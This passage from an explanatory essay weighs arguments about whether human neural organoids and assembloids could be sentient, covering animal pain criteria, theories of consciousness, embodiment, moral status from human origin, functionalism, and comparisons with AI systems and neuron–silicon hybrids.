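*Neural Organoids* (2026), a paper in the Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics, defends this view in detail. It shares the moral starting point of the case for precaution but disagrees about the evidence. It examines three arguments that organoids are or could become sentient, based on analogy with animals that feel, a theory linking brain function to sentience, and a general philosophical theory. It concludes that none justifies restrictions on present organoids or on those that laboratories are likely to make in the near to medium term.

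### Analogy with animals

A cortical organoid has a far simpler structure than a mouse brain. *Neural Organoids* makes this point in reply to the crudest analogy, which is that mice feel, mice have a cortex, and a cortical organoid is a piece of cortex. It notes that a mouse has about 14 million neurons in its cortex alone. One recent estimate sorts the neurons of the whole mouse brain into 29 main classes and 315 subclasses, which cluster in particular regions.

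The part of this reply about structure is stronger than the part about neuron numbers, because published counts for organoids vary widely. Nestor and Wilson's sceptical article, *Assessing the Utility of Organoid Intelligence* (2025), gives 100,000 to 200,000. *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), the report of the Asilomar Conference of scientists, ethicists and others in California, gives one to two million for the larger ones. Wood, Wang and colleagues, who think the sceptics are overconfident, give tens of millions in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* (2025).

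For animals much less like us than mice, such as crabs, octopuses and insects, biologists look for specific signs of pain. *Neural Organoids* takes eight criteria from that work, the first three about the nervous system and the other five about behaviour.

| Criterion | What it requires of an animal | An isolated cortical organoid |
|---|---|---|
| Nociception | Receptors that respond to harmful stimuli (nociceptors) | Fails: no such receptors |
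| Sensory integration | Brain regions that can combine information from different senses | Unclear: cortical tissue, but no senses |
| Integrated nociception | Nerve pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | Fails: no such pathways |
| Analgesia | Painkillers or the animal's own chemistry alter its response to harm | Not applicable: no behaviour |
| Motivational trade-offs | The animal weighs avoiding harm against gaining a reward | Not applicable: no behaviour |
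| Flexible self-protection | The animal tends or guards the place where it is hurt | Not applicable: no behaviour |
| Associative learning | The animal links harm with a neutral signal, or learns new ways to avoid it | Not applicable: no behaviour |
| Analgesia preference | The injured animal learns to seek out painkillers | Not applicable: no behaviour |

The paper is inconsistent about sensory integration. Its abstract lists this among the things that organoids lack, but its main text treats it as an exception. Both positions have some merit, because cortex is the right sort of tissue for combining information from the senses, but an isolated organoid has no senses to supply any.

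The table should not be read as a score of nought out of eight, because the five behavioural criteria provide no evidence either way. Goddard, Tomaskovic-Crook and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness* that a disembodied organoid offers no practical way to look for the signs that people rely on in humans and animals. If an organoid would lie still whether or not it felt anything, its stillness should not change anyone's estimate of the probability that it feels something, whether that estimate began at 1 in 1,000 or any other figure. The absence of nociceptors does count against the tissue feeling pain, though not against every other kind of suffering.

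The sceptics can accept that. They are answering people who say that organoids resemble sentient animals, and a crab's resemblance to those animals is persuasive largely because of how it behaves. Organoids lack such behaviour, so the analogy doesn't support the idea that they feel, though this doesn't show that they don't.

Laboratories can give an organoid something like behaviour by connecting it to a computer and training it. *Neural Organoids* argues that responding usefully to an input is not evidence of feeling. The chemical phenol attracts the bacterium *E. coli* and repels a species of *Salmonella*, but nobody concludes that *E. coli* enjoys phenol or that the *Salmonella* suffers from it. The paper adds that even if an organoid learned to dose itself with a painkiller, this would not show that it was in pain.

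That last example is awkward because seeking out painkillers is the eighth criterion. If it doesn't count as evidence in an organoid, one might ask why it counts in an injured animal. A reasonable answer is that relief from pain would explain the animal's learning, whereas the researchers' correction signals could explain a trained organoid's. This answer depends on how the behaviour arose, so an organoid that started dosing itself without such training would be harder to dismiss.

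### The assembloid with a pain pathway

Sergiu Pasca's four-part assembloid, which models the route of pain signals from the skin to the brain, changes some of the entries in the table. Goldman (2025) reports in *By re-creating neural pathway in dish, Stanford Medicine research may speed pain treatment* that once the parts had fused, waves of activity began to travel spontaneously along the chain from the sensory organoid to the cortical one. When the researchers applied capsaicin, the substance that makes chilli peppers burn, to the sensory organoid, more waves followed immediately.

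The researchers then altered Nav1.7, a sodium channel common on the neurons that detect harm. Some people inherit a form of it that makes them extremely sensitive to pain, and assembloids with that form produced waves more often. Other people lack a working version and cannot feel pain. *Human assembloid model of the ascending neural sensory pathway* reports that with the channel disabled, the sensory neurons still fired in response to a pain-inducing chemical, but the four parts no longer fired in step.

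So this tissue has neurons that respond to harmful stimuli and a working path from them to cortex. It arguably meets the first criterion and partly meets the third. *Neural Organoids* treats such an assembloid as something laboratories might build in the future, but Stanford researchers had published this one a year earlier.

The paper adds that nociceptors and cortex together might still not be enough for pain, and Pasca agrees on this point. He told Goldman that the assembloids feel no pain because they only transmit signals, which other parts of a brain would have to process before anything felt unpleasant. Alta Charo, an emerita professor of law and bioethics, similarly says in KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* that there is no suffering without the circuitry for aversion. Another expert, Bannister, says in The Scientist's *Neural assembloids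 recreate a key pain sensing circuit in a dish* that the model also lacks the pathways the brain uses to adjust signals from the spinal cord.

These are good reasons to doubt that the assembloid feels pain as people do. Even a healthy person can detect harm without yet feeling pain, and may pull a hand from a hot pan before it hurts. Several brain areas are typically active when someone is in pain, including the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the somatosensory cortex, and the assembloid models only the last of these. Still, the argument assumes that scientists know which regions make pain unpleasant, and that no simpler arrangement could do so. It also applies only until someone adds the missing regions.

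A more general reason for doubt is that current organoids, according to the Asilomar report, lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that scientists think consciousness requires in mammals. That is true of an organoid of cortex alone, but some assembloids now have such connections. The Stanford assembloid has a working connection from thalamic to cortical tissue, and in 2019 another group fused thalamic and cortical organoids that grew fibres into each other, though neither has the dense two-way circuits of a brain.

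### Arguments from theories

The second route starts from a scientific theory of consciousness and asks whether organoids meet its conditions. This is difficult partly because a recent review counted 22 such theories, which can disagree about whether the same activity indicates consciousness. *Neural Organoids* adds that many leading theories assume a brain with specialised parts. Their supporters argue about what the prefrontal cortex contributes, for example, but an organoid has no prefrontal cortex connected to the rest of a brain. For the same reason, measures that work in patients, such as the perturbational complexity index, may not work in organoids.

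Wood and colleagues think the theories support the possibility of organoid consciousness more than this suggests. They cite integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much information a system generates as a unified whole. On some readings, even very simple systems meet its threshold. They also cite global workspace theory, according to which consciousness arises when a brain broadcasts information widely across its networks. They think the synchronised activity of organoids could develop into something like this broadcasting.

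The first theory does allow for the possibility that organoids are conscious. The second gives much less support, because many neurons firing together is not yet a broadcast. A broadcast also requires the signal to carry information and other processes to use it, and nobody has shown either in an isolated organoid. Wood and colleagues also restrict their argument to organoids with several regions and to assembloids, so it doesn't cover the single-region organoids that many laboratories use, which are easier to reproduce.

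The third route gives the most direct support. Panpsychists hold that consciousness is present in at least some of the basic constituents of matter, and that human and animal consciousness is built from it. *Neural Organoids* supposes for the sake of argument that individual neurons are conscious. Organoids would then contain consciousness by definition.

Even if panpsychism were true and organoids had experiences, it would be unclear what anyone owed them. A single neuron's experience would presumably be very simple, and adding neurons need not make it richer or more unpleasant. The human cerebellum has many more neurons than a small mammal's whole brain, yet scientists generally agree that it is not conscious. To find out whether an organoid's experience mattered morally, a panpsychist would still have to compare the organoid with animals or apply a theory of brain function. The same would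 be true of neurons in a flat culture or in a slice of tissue from surgery.

### Two meanings of "possible"

*Neural Organoids* also argues that precautionary reasoning can trade on an ambiguity. Consider this argument:

1. If it is possible that something is sentient, people should take precautions on its behalf.
2. It is possible that cortical organoids are sentient.
3. Therefore, people should take precautions on behalf of cortical organoids.

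The argument for precautions has two premises: if it is possible that a system is conscious, we should take precautions, and it is possible that organoids are conscious. If "possible" means "not impossible", the second premise is easy to accept, because nobody can prove that an organoid feels nothing. But nobody can prove that of a thermostat either, so the first premise would require precautions for thermostats too. If "possible" means "likely", the first premise is sensible, but the second needs evidence that has not been supplied. The conclusion seems to follow only because "possible" changes meaning between the premises. The same reasoning would justify closing every bridge, because no engineer can rule out a collapse.

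This warning is fair, but it applies mainly to advocates of precaution who want laboratories to treat present organoids as conscious simply because the uncertainty persists. Birch's framework, by contrast, requires positive evidence before a possibility counts.

A risk can also be well above "not impossible" without being likely, and still justify precaution. Nobody should eat a mushroom with a 1-in-50 chance of being deadly, even though it is probably safe. *Neural Organoids* allows for such risks by setting the threshold for restricting research at a "non-trivial empirical likelihood" of good or bad experience. Birch would probably accept a similar threshold, and he did not regard the organoids of 2024 as sentience candidates, so the two positions on isolated cortical organoids are closer than they sound. They differ more over how to handle the next few years of research, and over whether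 a theory with few supporters can make a likelihood non-trivial.

### Croxford and Bayne's case

Sceptics have so far mostly argued that there is no good evidence that organoids feel anything. *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* (Croxford and Bayne, 2024) goes further and offers reasons to think that they don't. Its argument covers only "disembodied" organoids, which receive no sensory input and control nothing.

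Croxford and Bayne think precaution is appropriate only where there is reasonable suspicion of consciousness, meaning that consciousness is a live possibility on assumptions that experts broadly share. Newborn babies, some patients with severe brain damage and many animals pass this test. To find out whether organoids do, Croxford and Bayne look for constraints that most of the 22 theories of consciousness have in common, rather than choosing among the theories.

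One proposed constraint is that a brain has a real chance of being conscious only if it has had a body and interacted with the world. Every system that we know to be conscious has such a history. Signals from the body and senses also shape the brain physically, strengthening some connections and pruning others. For example, people born with cataracts in both eyes never see shapes properly if the cataracts are removed after the age of ten, whereas people who develop cataracts as adults can have them removed decades later and see normally at once.

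Croxford and Bayne argue that dreams are not a counterexample, even though a dreaming brain is largely cut off from its surroundings, because every brain known to dream has first spent a long time in a body. They make a similar argument about experiments in which stimulating a small area of cortex makes someone see a face. The area is part of a working brain, and there is no evidence that stimulating it in a dish would produce any experience.

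The other constraint is representation. Many otherwise different theories hold that a conscious system must represent something, such as an object, a state of the body or one of its own thoughts. A pattern represents something only if some system uses it to do so. Seaweed on a beach might happen to spell "dragon", but it is not a word until someone reads it. Croxford and Bayne think it extremely unlikely that anything in a disembodied organoid uses the organoid's activity to represent something. They say that people who accept this constraint should worry more about laptops and self-driving cars than about organoids.

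Birch bases the brainstem rule on Merker's theory that midbrain mechanisms are enough for simple feelings. Croxford and Bayne read Merker as saying that the midbrain is sufficient only when it combines information about the body with information about the outside world. If they are right, the case for the rule is weaker. A midbrain organoid with no body would have neither kind of information, so even regular cycles of rest and activity would not show that it met Merker's conditions.

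The embodiment constraint is less secure than the one about representation. Before organoids, practically every brain that anyone could study had developed in a body, so all the conscious ones would have done so whether or not consciousness requires it. The cataract cases show that vision needs early experience to develop well, but the patients do see something, and nobody doubts that they were conscious before the operation. Harvard's long-lived organoids also show that much maturation can happen without a body, although this isn't evidence that the right circuits form. Croxford and Bayne claim only to have shifted the burden of proof to those who reject the constraint.

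They also admit that integrated information theory and some other views allow for consciousness in disembodied organoids. They reply that these views also allow for it in thermostats or quarks, so anyone who took precautions on this basis would have to take them almost everywhere. This reply works against the claim that mere compatibility with a theory justifies precautions, but it is weaker against someone who thinks that integrated information theory is probably true and that an organoid scores much higher on it than a thermostat.

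Other sceptics think the question itself is confused. Nestor and Wilson say that equating organised electrical activity with sentience is what Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake, like that of a visitor who has seen all the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. Wood and colleagues describe a related objection, that consciousness belongs to a whole organism and it is a fallacy to attribute it to a part of the brain. Both objections are useful warnings against inferring feeling directly from a recording. But an organoid is not part of any organism, and calling it a mere part assumes that it could not be a subject in its own right, which is the question at issue.

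### What organoid scientists told interviewers

Scientists who work with organoids mostly share these doubts. Lavazza and Chinaia (2023), in *Human cerebral organoids*, interviewed 21 of them by video between December 2020 and February 2022, for about half an hour each. Seventeen worked in biology or a related field. The questions varied with the conversation and covered consciousness, moral status, transplants into animals, research rules and the interviewees' experience.

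Nearly all the scientists (at least 17) doubted that consciousness could emerge in the organoids that existed at the time. They gave three reasons: organoids are too small and simple, they don't interact with an environment, and nobody has a precise definition of consciousness or pain or a validated way to measure them. The third is a reason to doubt any confident answer, including that organoids can't be conscious. Most of the scientists saw no ethically relevant difference between organoids and other tissue.

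The respondents were less united about the future. Only between four and nine expressed doubt that consciousness would ever emerge, though the others did not necessarily disagree, since the conversations varied. Lavazza and Chinaia write that all the respondents would change their views if sentience were found in larger organoids, but they count only 10 to 16 who agreed that this would affect how scientists use them.

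Inarimori, Kataoka and colleagues review this study and 12 others in *Human brain organoids and stakeholders' attitudes* (2026). In one of the others, 24 molecular systems engineers in the United States and Europe called the ethical worries premature and expected the main problems to come with clinical trials. In another, 184 researchers at an organoid conference in China held diverse views on consciousness. That is the largest of the three samples of scientists, and its diversity of views suggests that the agreement among the 21 may not be typical.

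Interviews like these are good evidence of what researchers worry about, mostly donors' consent and how to talk to the public, but much weaker evidence about whether organoids feel. People who grow organoids know their anatomy better than philosophers do, but they have no special knowledge of what anatomy consciousness requires, and they may have an interest in avoiding new rules. Many of the researchers whom Lavazza and Chinaia contacted never replied, and it is hard to guess what they would have said. Looking like a blob is also weak evidence that an organoid can't feel, since a living human brain doesn't look as if it could feel anything either.

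The interviews are also getting old. In *Human brain organoids and their ethical issues* (December 2023), Lavazza and Chinaia themselves recommended repeating them because the research had moved on. They give an example from October 2022, when a group of ethicists and scientists declared public worries about consciousness biologically unfounded for the foreseeable future, partly because organoids had no systematic sensory input or output. Six days earlier, another paper had reported that human organoids in the brains of young rats responded to sensory input from the rats and could drive reward-seeking behaviour.

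The rat experiment is weaker evidence against the group's statement about inputs than it appears, because the statement concerned organoids in general. The experiment used transplants, for which the group recommended relying on animal-welfare rules. Pasca was an author of both papers, so the group almost certainly knew of the result. The experiment does show that a statement that is true of organoids in a dish can quickly become false once researchers put them to use.

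### Waiting for better evidence

Wood and colleagues object that the burden of proof lies with the sceptics. Scientists value organoids because they develop as a fetal brain does, and a human brain becomes conscious somewhere along that path. Anyone who says that organoids will follow the path but stop short of consciousness should explain why. Wood and colleagues regard the limits on size, blood supply and complexity as temporary. In September 2025 they wrote that organoids had reached the gene activity of a fetal brain at 24 weeks but not beyond. Within a year, Harvard researchers had reported organoids at stages that normally follow birth.

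This is a good reply to the claim that organoids will never be conscious, but a weaker one to the claim that present organoids need no protection. An organoid's cells can develop as fast as those of a fetal brain even when the organoid's regions are missing or scattered. Wood and colleagues themselves concede that a mature organoid might be an "empty house", with the right networks but no experience.

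A more practical worry is that laboratories may already have made many organoids that feel by the time the evidence is good enough for the sceptics. Insoo Hyun, a bioethicist who helped to write guidelines for stem cell researchers about five years ago, told KIOS that the group's attitude then was to wait and see, and that the technology had reached the point of concern rather quickly. The Asilomar report recommends setting up monitoring while the risks are still theoretical. Sceptics can agree to that, since watching for warning signs doesn't imply that any organoid already has moral status. Nestor and Wilson worry about more burdensome rules based on speculation, which they think could hold back useful research and damage public trust. They also think that talk of organoid "intelligence" invites such rules.

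Monitoring helps only if people decide beforehand what would count as a warning. *Neural Organoids* suggests integrated circuits between the thalamus and cortex, or sustained activity that depends on stimuli and passes an accepted threshold of complexity. Either finding would count only if more than one theory of consciousness linked it to experience. After such a warning, researchers would have to justify their experiments, and might have to follow animal-welfare standards, avoid painful procedures or stop. Elsewhere the paper seems to require only one well-supported theory. The difference could matter a great deal for an organoid with a working brainstem, which might satisfy a midbrain theory and no other.

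Croxford and Bayne limit their argument to organoids without a body or a substitute for one. They exclude transplants and organoids linked to robots or computers, and say there may be a strong case for precaution with these, though whether any of them is conscious would be a further question. The pole-balancing organoids from Santa Cruz already fall outside the argument, because they had both an input and an output. Their environment was very simple, consisting of a pole on a cart, and Croxford and Bayne don't say how complex an environment an organoid would need.

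## Whether it matters that the tissue is human or made of living neurons

Some people worry about organoids because the cells are human, and some because they are living neurons rather than computer chips. The first worry rests on the claim that human origin, potential or social meaning gives tissue moral weight even if it feels nothing. The second rests on the claim that living neurons are more likely to feel than silicon. A person can accept either claim without the other. Mouse neurons are as alive as human ones, so the second claim is no reason to favour human tissue.

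We can test the claim about human origin by comparing two hypothetical organoids, one grown from human cells and one from mouse cells. They have the same number of neurons, equally complex connections and the same patterns of firing, and neither feels anything. If people owe the human one more, the reason must be something other than its experiences. Experiments have already used both kinds, with human organoids in the Braille study and mouse organoids in the pole-balancing study.

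### Lavazza and Reichlin's three sets of reasons

In *Human Brain Organoids*, Lavazza and Massimo Reichlin give three sets of reasons for moral concern: organoids might become conscious, growing them might change how people treat human life in general, and joining them to computers or animals raises problems of its own.

The possibility of consciousness doesn't apply to the unfeeling pair. But Lavazza and Reichlin also consider a sentient organoid, which they rank below human beings and probably below mammals that form relationships. They suggest it might rank above a mouse or a parrot, much as people generally rank a human individual above an animal.

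That comparison is weak because people who put a human being above a mouse usually have in mind a person with plans, relationships and a life to lose, and an organoid has none of these. "Human" here refers only to the source of the cells. If a cortical organoid felt a moment of discomfort, having a human donor would not make that discomfort richer or more human-like.

Suppose a human and a non-human organoid feel the same mild discomfort, and a researcher has one dose of anaesthetic. Lavazza wrote in 2020 that a conscious organoid would deserve special consideration insofar as it has experiences and is of human origin, which seems to favour giving the dose to the human one. But if the discomfort is the same, it is hard to see why human origin should decide which organoid gets the dose.

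*Animus*, an article on animals with human organoids in their brains, holds that function matters morally and that it makes no difference whether a neuron is natural or artificial, carbon or silicon. It quotes the neurobiologist Giorgia Quadrato, who says that rats given human organoids did no better than other rats on learning tests. This result concerns abilities rather than feelings, but it shows that human cells do not automatically bring human capacities.

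Origin may still be useful evidence of what tissue might become. The Harvard organoids matured on roughly the schedule of a human brain. This is a reason to monitor human tissue more closely, but it does not distinguish between the two organoids in the example, which are already equally complex.

The concern about attitudes comes from an analogy with artificial wombs, devices that might one day carry a whole pregnancy outside the body. One fear is that people would come to see a child as the product of a mechanical process, open to quality control. Lavazza and Reichlin think that growing human neural tissue could encourage a similarly manipulative attitude, even though it produces no child, and that this attitude could spread to embryos and fetuses.

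This does distinguish the human organoid from the mouse one, because nobody expects a mouse organoid to have that effect. But the concern is about people rather than the organoid, and Lavazza and Reichlin present the effect as a predicted risk, not as something anyone has observed. Laboratories have grown human cells for decades without obviously making anyone careless about fetuses. Lavazza and Reichlin's best answer is that the brain is a special case, because people associate it with being human more than any other organ.

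The remaining reasons concern devices that run partly on human neurons, whose owners might become attached to them or be disturbed by them. Lavazza and Reichlin find no argument in principle against using human cells to improve a machine. They think objections based on dignity are easy to avoid, for example by altering the cells' DNA so that it matches nobody who has ever lived. The strongest argument, in their view, is that most users would be uncomfortable. They compare such devices to lab-grown human meat, which might spare animals but which nobody needs to impose on a public that finds it repellent.

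Discomfort deserves some weight in deciding what to sell, but it is an unstable basis for protecting tissue. Lavazza and Reichlin admit that discomfort might fade as people get used to what causes it, and they would not defer to a taboo that discriminates against people, such as one on interracial marriage. An argument based on discomfort also gives no protection to an organoid inside a machine whose users never learn it is there.

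They worry that human tissue might make an animal's mind more human, or change what it feels in ways nobody could detect. They recommend against transplanting it into animals, except into rodents for research on severe diseases. The animal can certainly feel, so there is reason for caution whether or not the tissue is human. A transplant of mouse neurons that made a dog suffer more would be just as bad as a transplant of human neurons that did the same.

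### Embryos, species membership and potential

Many people believe that an early embryo deserves protection even though it feels nothing, so it is the natural comparison for an unfeeling organoid. *When to create embryos or organoids for research* (Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Earp, 2025) works out what each view of what embryos are owed implies for the choice between embryo and organoid research, without trying to settle which view is right.

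Capacity accounts base moral status on what a being can already do or experience, such as being conscious, reasoning or forming preferences. An early embryo has none of these capacities. Porsdam Mann and colleagues conclude that someone with this view may have reason to prefer embryonic brain tissue to organoids, because embryonic tissue has a normal structure and develops blood vessels, whereas organoids grow irregularly. They also think scientists know more about when consciousness begins in a fetus than in an organoid. They consider consciousness unlikely before 24 weeks of pregnancy and conscious pain unlikely before 28, so a limit set well before then would leave a margin of safety.

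The conclusion is less secure than it looks if fetuses are as poorly understood as Birch believes. There is also a practical obstacle, because growing human embryos beyond day 14 is still technically difficult and many countries forbid it. Researchers have, however, grown monkey embryos in a dish to day 25.

Other people think an embryo has moral status because it belongs to the human species or because it could become a person. On either view, research that destroys embryos is wrong even at their earliest stage, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues say that scientists should then improve organoids instead, with firm limits on their complexity. The people most protective of embryos may therefore have the strongest reason to support organoid research.

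Neither side can easily defend the 14-day rule. If moral status depends on species or potential, an embryo on day 13 deserves as much protection as one on day 15, and if it depends on capacities, 14 days is far too early. Mary Warnock, who chaired the British committee behind the rule, said she chose the number "simply because everyone can count up to 14". Lavazza and Reichlin suggest that a longer version of the rule could apply to organoids capable of sentience, but concede that the analogy is poor, since an embryo tends to develop into a fully conscious organism. An organoid limit based on the embryo rule would be simple to enforce, but the number of days would need a new justification.

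The three accounts give the following results for the human organoid and its mouse counterpart.

On a capacity account there is no difference between them, because neither has any relevant capacity.

Species membership would be a reason to favour the human organoid only if "human" means the same for tissue as for people. A donated kidney is human but is not a member of the human species, and an organoid is more like the kidney than like the donor. If human DNA were enough, a dish of human skin cells would qualify too, but Lavazza and Reichlin say that growing those raises no moral concern.

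*Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* agrees that human neurons alone do not confer moral status. It adds that organoids differ from embryos because people engineer them for human purposes, and that this is relevant to their moral status. Organoids' different development matters if it affects what the tissue can become. The purpose seems irrelevant, since a child conceived partly to be a bone-marrow donor matters no less than any other child.

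Potential does not favour the human organoid much either. Neither organoid can grow into a person, as an embryo in a womb can. Engineers might one day build the human organoid into something conscious, but they might do the same with the mouse organoid. They could also start from the donor's skin cells, so if this kind of potential counted, it would count for nearly every cell in the body.

A human organoid still means something to other people, including the donor, who may have consented to some uses and not others. This can justify handling the tissue with respect, as people do with a dead body although it can no longer suffer. It doesn't show that anyone owes anything to the organoid itself.

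### Functionalism

The dispute over whether living neurons are more likely than silicon to feel is mainly about consciousness, not morality. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system behaves and how its internal states affect one another, not on what it is made of. Computational functionalists hold more specifically that it depends on the computations the system performs. If they are right, any machine that ran the right program would be conscious.

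Rouleau and Levin (2023), in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, defend a broad version of functionalism. They call a function "multiply realizable" if it can be implemented in many ways, and "substrate-independent" if it needs no particular material. Their example is computation, which cells and electronic circuits can both do. They think the same is true of learning, decision-making and probably sentience, by which they mean any subjective experience, pleasant or not.

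In the best-known argument for functionalism, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the old neurons did, so the person's behavior doesn't change. Replacing one neuron would surely not end consciousness. If replacing a million would, then the person's experience either fades while they continue to insist that nothing has changed, or vanishes when one particular neuron is replaced. Both possibilities seem absurd, so the silicon brain is probably conscious.

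In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth gives two main replies to the neuron-replacement argument. The first, from the philosopher Ned Block, is that the argument assumes its conclusion. If consciousness depends on the material, experience would change as the neurons were replaced, whether or not the person noticed. The second is that the replacement parts may be impossible to make. Neurons use nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon part would have to detect it at an enormous number of points. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism, so a perfect substitute would need a metabolism too.

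Seth's essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* says that the thought experiment therefore "fails at its first hurdle". He is more careful in his academic paper, where he says that such points do not disprove the possibility of silicon consciousness. The careful version is right, because a functionalist can answer that a copy may not need every detail, just as people remain conscious after a drink or a sleepless night has altered their brain chemistry. No one has yet shown which details matter.

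Functionalism also has the awkward implication that if the people of a nation passed signals to one another in the pattern of a brain's neurons, the nation as a whole would feel pleasure or pain. Block pointed this out in 1978, and *AI and Consciousness* (2026) repeats it. Most people find this incredible, but intuition may not be much of a guide here, because it is nearly as hard to believe, when looking at a few cells under a microscope, that enough of them could produce pain.

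### The view that life matters

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though not all of them are. He starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects the predictions that fail. Some predictions concern the state of the body, such as its heart rate or blood oxygen, and help the brain keep the body alive. Seth connects emotions and moods with this regulation. He then argues that the drive to stay alive extends to individual cells, which continually rebuild their own parts. A computer does not produce itself, and its software can easily be separated from its hardware, whereas he says a brain has no such division.

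Seth also points out that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. A simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness were a kind of computation. The point is fair, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Seth thinks consciousness is more like rain, while functionalists think it is like arithmetic, which a simulated calculator really does perform.

Seth admits that he has no decisive argument and that he holds a minority view. He argues partly that everything people agree is conscious is also alive. This has the same weakness as Croxford and Bayne's point about bodies, because until recently nothing without life could do anything that looked like thinking. The step from body to cell is also hard to follow. A liver cell rebuilds itself too, so something more than life must separate conscious tissue from the rest.

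The two camps can be closer than their names suggest. According to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), Peter Godfrey-Smith holds a "fine-grained functionalism" on which material matters in practice because important details of function depend on it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats even the philosopher John Searle's biological naturalism as a possible form of functionalism, since a different material might in principle have the same causal powers as neurons. It suggests that consciousness in any material may need a biological style of computation, which lacks the clear separation of levels found in a digital computer. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) similarly proposes using biology as a guide to which kinds of processing are crucial.

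On these readings, the disagreement is about how much of a neuron's detail a system has to reproduce. That is at least partly a scientific question, but evidence from human beings alone can't answer it, because every conscious person has both the cells and the organisation. Block argues, in work that *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) cites, that introspection does not show which of the two is responsible for consciousness.

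### Organoids compared with AI systems

Brain cells and the abilities associated with brains don't always occur together. An organoid has brain cells, with their membranes, chemical messengers and metabolism, but does little of what a brain does. Large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, can reason and hold a conversation without any of these cells.

The likeness in function may go beyond conversation. In a commentary on the discovery of a "J-space" in the middle layers of one language model, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) found several close similarities with the global workspace that they think makes information conscious in people. They say the model approximates the functional architecture of conscious processing, but urge caution because it has no body or lasting memory of events, and differs from people in its anatomy and sense of self.

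A computational functionalist should therefore take consciousness in language models more seriously than in present organoids, which have no known workspace. Seth, by contrast, is more worried about consciousness emerging by accident in organoids than in any new language model.

Seth's theory supports that ranking only in part. An organoid is alive, so it meets a requirement that a language model does not. But Seth attributes feeling to the regulation of a body, and an organoid has no body to regulate. An incubator and a technician keep it alive. Seth says that if he is right, a body is probably very important and perhaps necessary for consciousness, and he calls organoids an interesting test case for whether consciousness could exist without one.

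Wood and colleagues suggest that brain organoids may develop brain functions because they organise themselves, as heart organoids do. The cells of a heart organoid arrange themselves into heart-like tissue and start to beat, which they summarise as "structure begets function". The analogy gives limited support, because a heart organoid beats but does not circulate blood around a body. The equivalent of beating in a brain organoid is neurons firing together, which everyone already accepts that they do. It is unknown whether consciousness is more like the beating or the circulation.

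Researchers have recently made several arguments against consciousness in any AI. *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (Seth, Block and Tononi, 2026) says that evidence from neuroscience suggests intelligence is not enough for subjective experience. If so, an organoid's success at a task is not enough to show that it is conscious.

Giulio Tononi, one of the three, originated integrated information theory, on which conventional AI is not conscious, for a reason unrelated to life. As Seth explains, the theory looks at how the physical parts of a system affect one another, whatever those parts are made of. On this theory, a network in which signals only travel forwards has no consciousness, while one with the right physical loops has some. *Brain Organoid Computing* (2025) calls it the only widely acknowledged theory on which organoids already count as conscious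 to some degree. So someone could worry more about organoids than about chatbots, as Seth does, and still think that being alive is irrelevant to consciousness.

A theory by the neuroscientist Izi Stoll and the philosopher Asger Kirkeby-Hinrup comes closer to tying consciousness to neurons. According to Mint's *Understanding consciousness* (2026), they locate it in electrical activity across the membranes of cortical neurons. During an "up-state", ions shift the neurons' voltages up and down, so that their firing becomes probabilistic rather than a fixed response to input. Stoll and Kirkeby-Hinrup infer that present language models can never be conscious, but they can imagine engineers producing consciousness in living tissue outside a body. On this theory, a cortical organoid has suitable cells but would also need the right activity. Even if the theory correctly describes how human brains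 produce consciousness, it would take a further argument to show that nothing else could produce it.

Pope Leo XIV has excluded AI on broader grounds. His encyclical, quoted in *Don't dethrone consciousness!*, says that AI systems have no experiences or body and do not mature through relationships. An organoid has no body or relationships either, so those two features cannot separate it from a chatbot. The essay accepts that language models may be intelligent but denies that they are conscious. It contrasts them with its author's newborn daughter, who can do very little and is valuable anyway. The contrast is a good warning against measuring moral importance by performance, but it is weaker support for valuing organoids, because a newborn has a whole brain and a body.

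### Unconventional and hybrid systems

Rouleau and Levin observe that for most of history, people could tell roughly how to treat a thing by tapping it. A metallic thud meant it was a machine, and if it felt soft and warm, it probably deserved some care. They think bioengineering is making this rule useless. Their examples include "hybrots", which are robots controlled by living neurons, and xenobots, which are small moving assemblies of frog cells with abilities that evolutionary history doesn't explain.

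Some researchers want scientists to judge every system by how it responds, regardless of its origin or material, and to use the same standards and words for all of them. They note that slime moulds and even some materials change their responses with experience, in ways that people would call learning in an animal.

This is a useful corrective where the subject is learning. It supports the claim about sentience much less strongly because, as Rouleau and Levin acknowledge, the same responses could in principle occur without any feeling. Lavazza and Reichlin raise a further problem with basing moral status on observable behaviour. An organoid with no way to act would get no protection even if it were suffering, while a fluent chatbot might get a great deal. Rouleau and Levin treat behaviour as a stopgap until someone finds a better measure.

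The main views differ most clearly over devices that combine living neurons with silicon.

| View | What it implies for a neuron–silicon hybrid |
|---|---|
| Human origin matters in itself | Human neurons give the device a claim that mouse neurons would not, even if it feels nothing |
| Species membership or potential matters | The device has no claim unless it counts as a human organism or can develop into a person |
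| Only capacities matter | The cells' origin is irrelevant, except as evidence of what the device can experience |
| Computational functionalism | The silicon could be part of the conscious system, and could replace the neurons if it ran the same computation |
| Fine-grained functionalism | Replacing neurons could end consciousness if the silicon lost details such as timing or the spread of chemicals |
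| Biological naturalism | A hybrid could be conscious only if it were alive in the relevant sense, which ordinary electronics are not |
| Integrated information theory | The physical loops decide, so the conscious part could be the tissue alone, tissue and silicon together, or nothing |

A functionalist has little reason to worry about present hybrids. The tissue in the Braille study contributed little to the system's performance. The pole-balancing organoids contributed more, but the whole system performed one very simple task. Adding a powerful language model to such a device would make its behaviour far more impressive without changing the neurons, so it would be a mistake to judge the tissue by the conversation.

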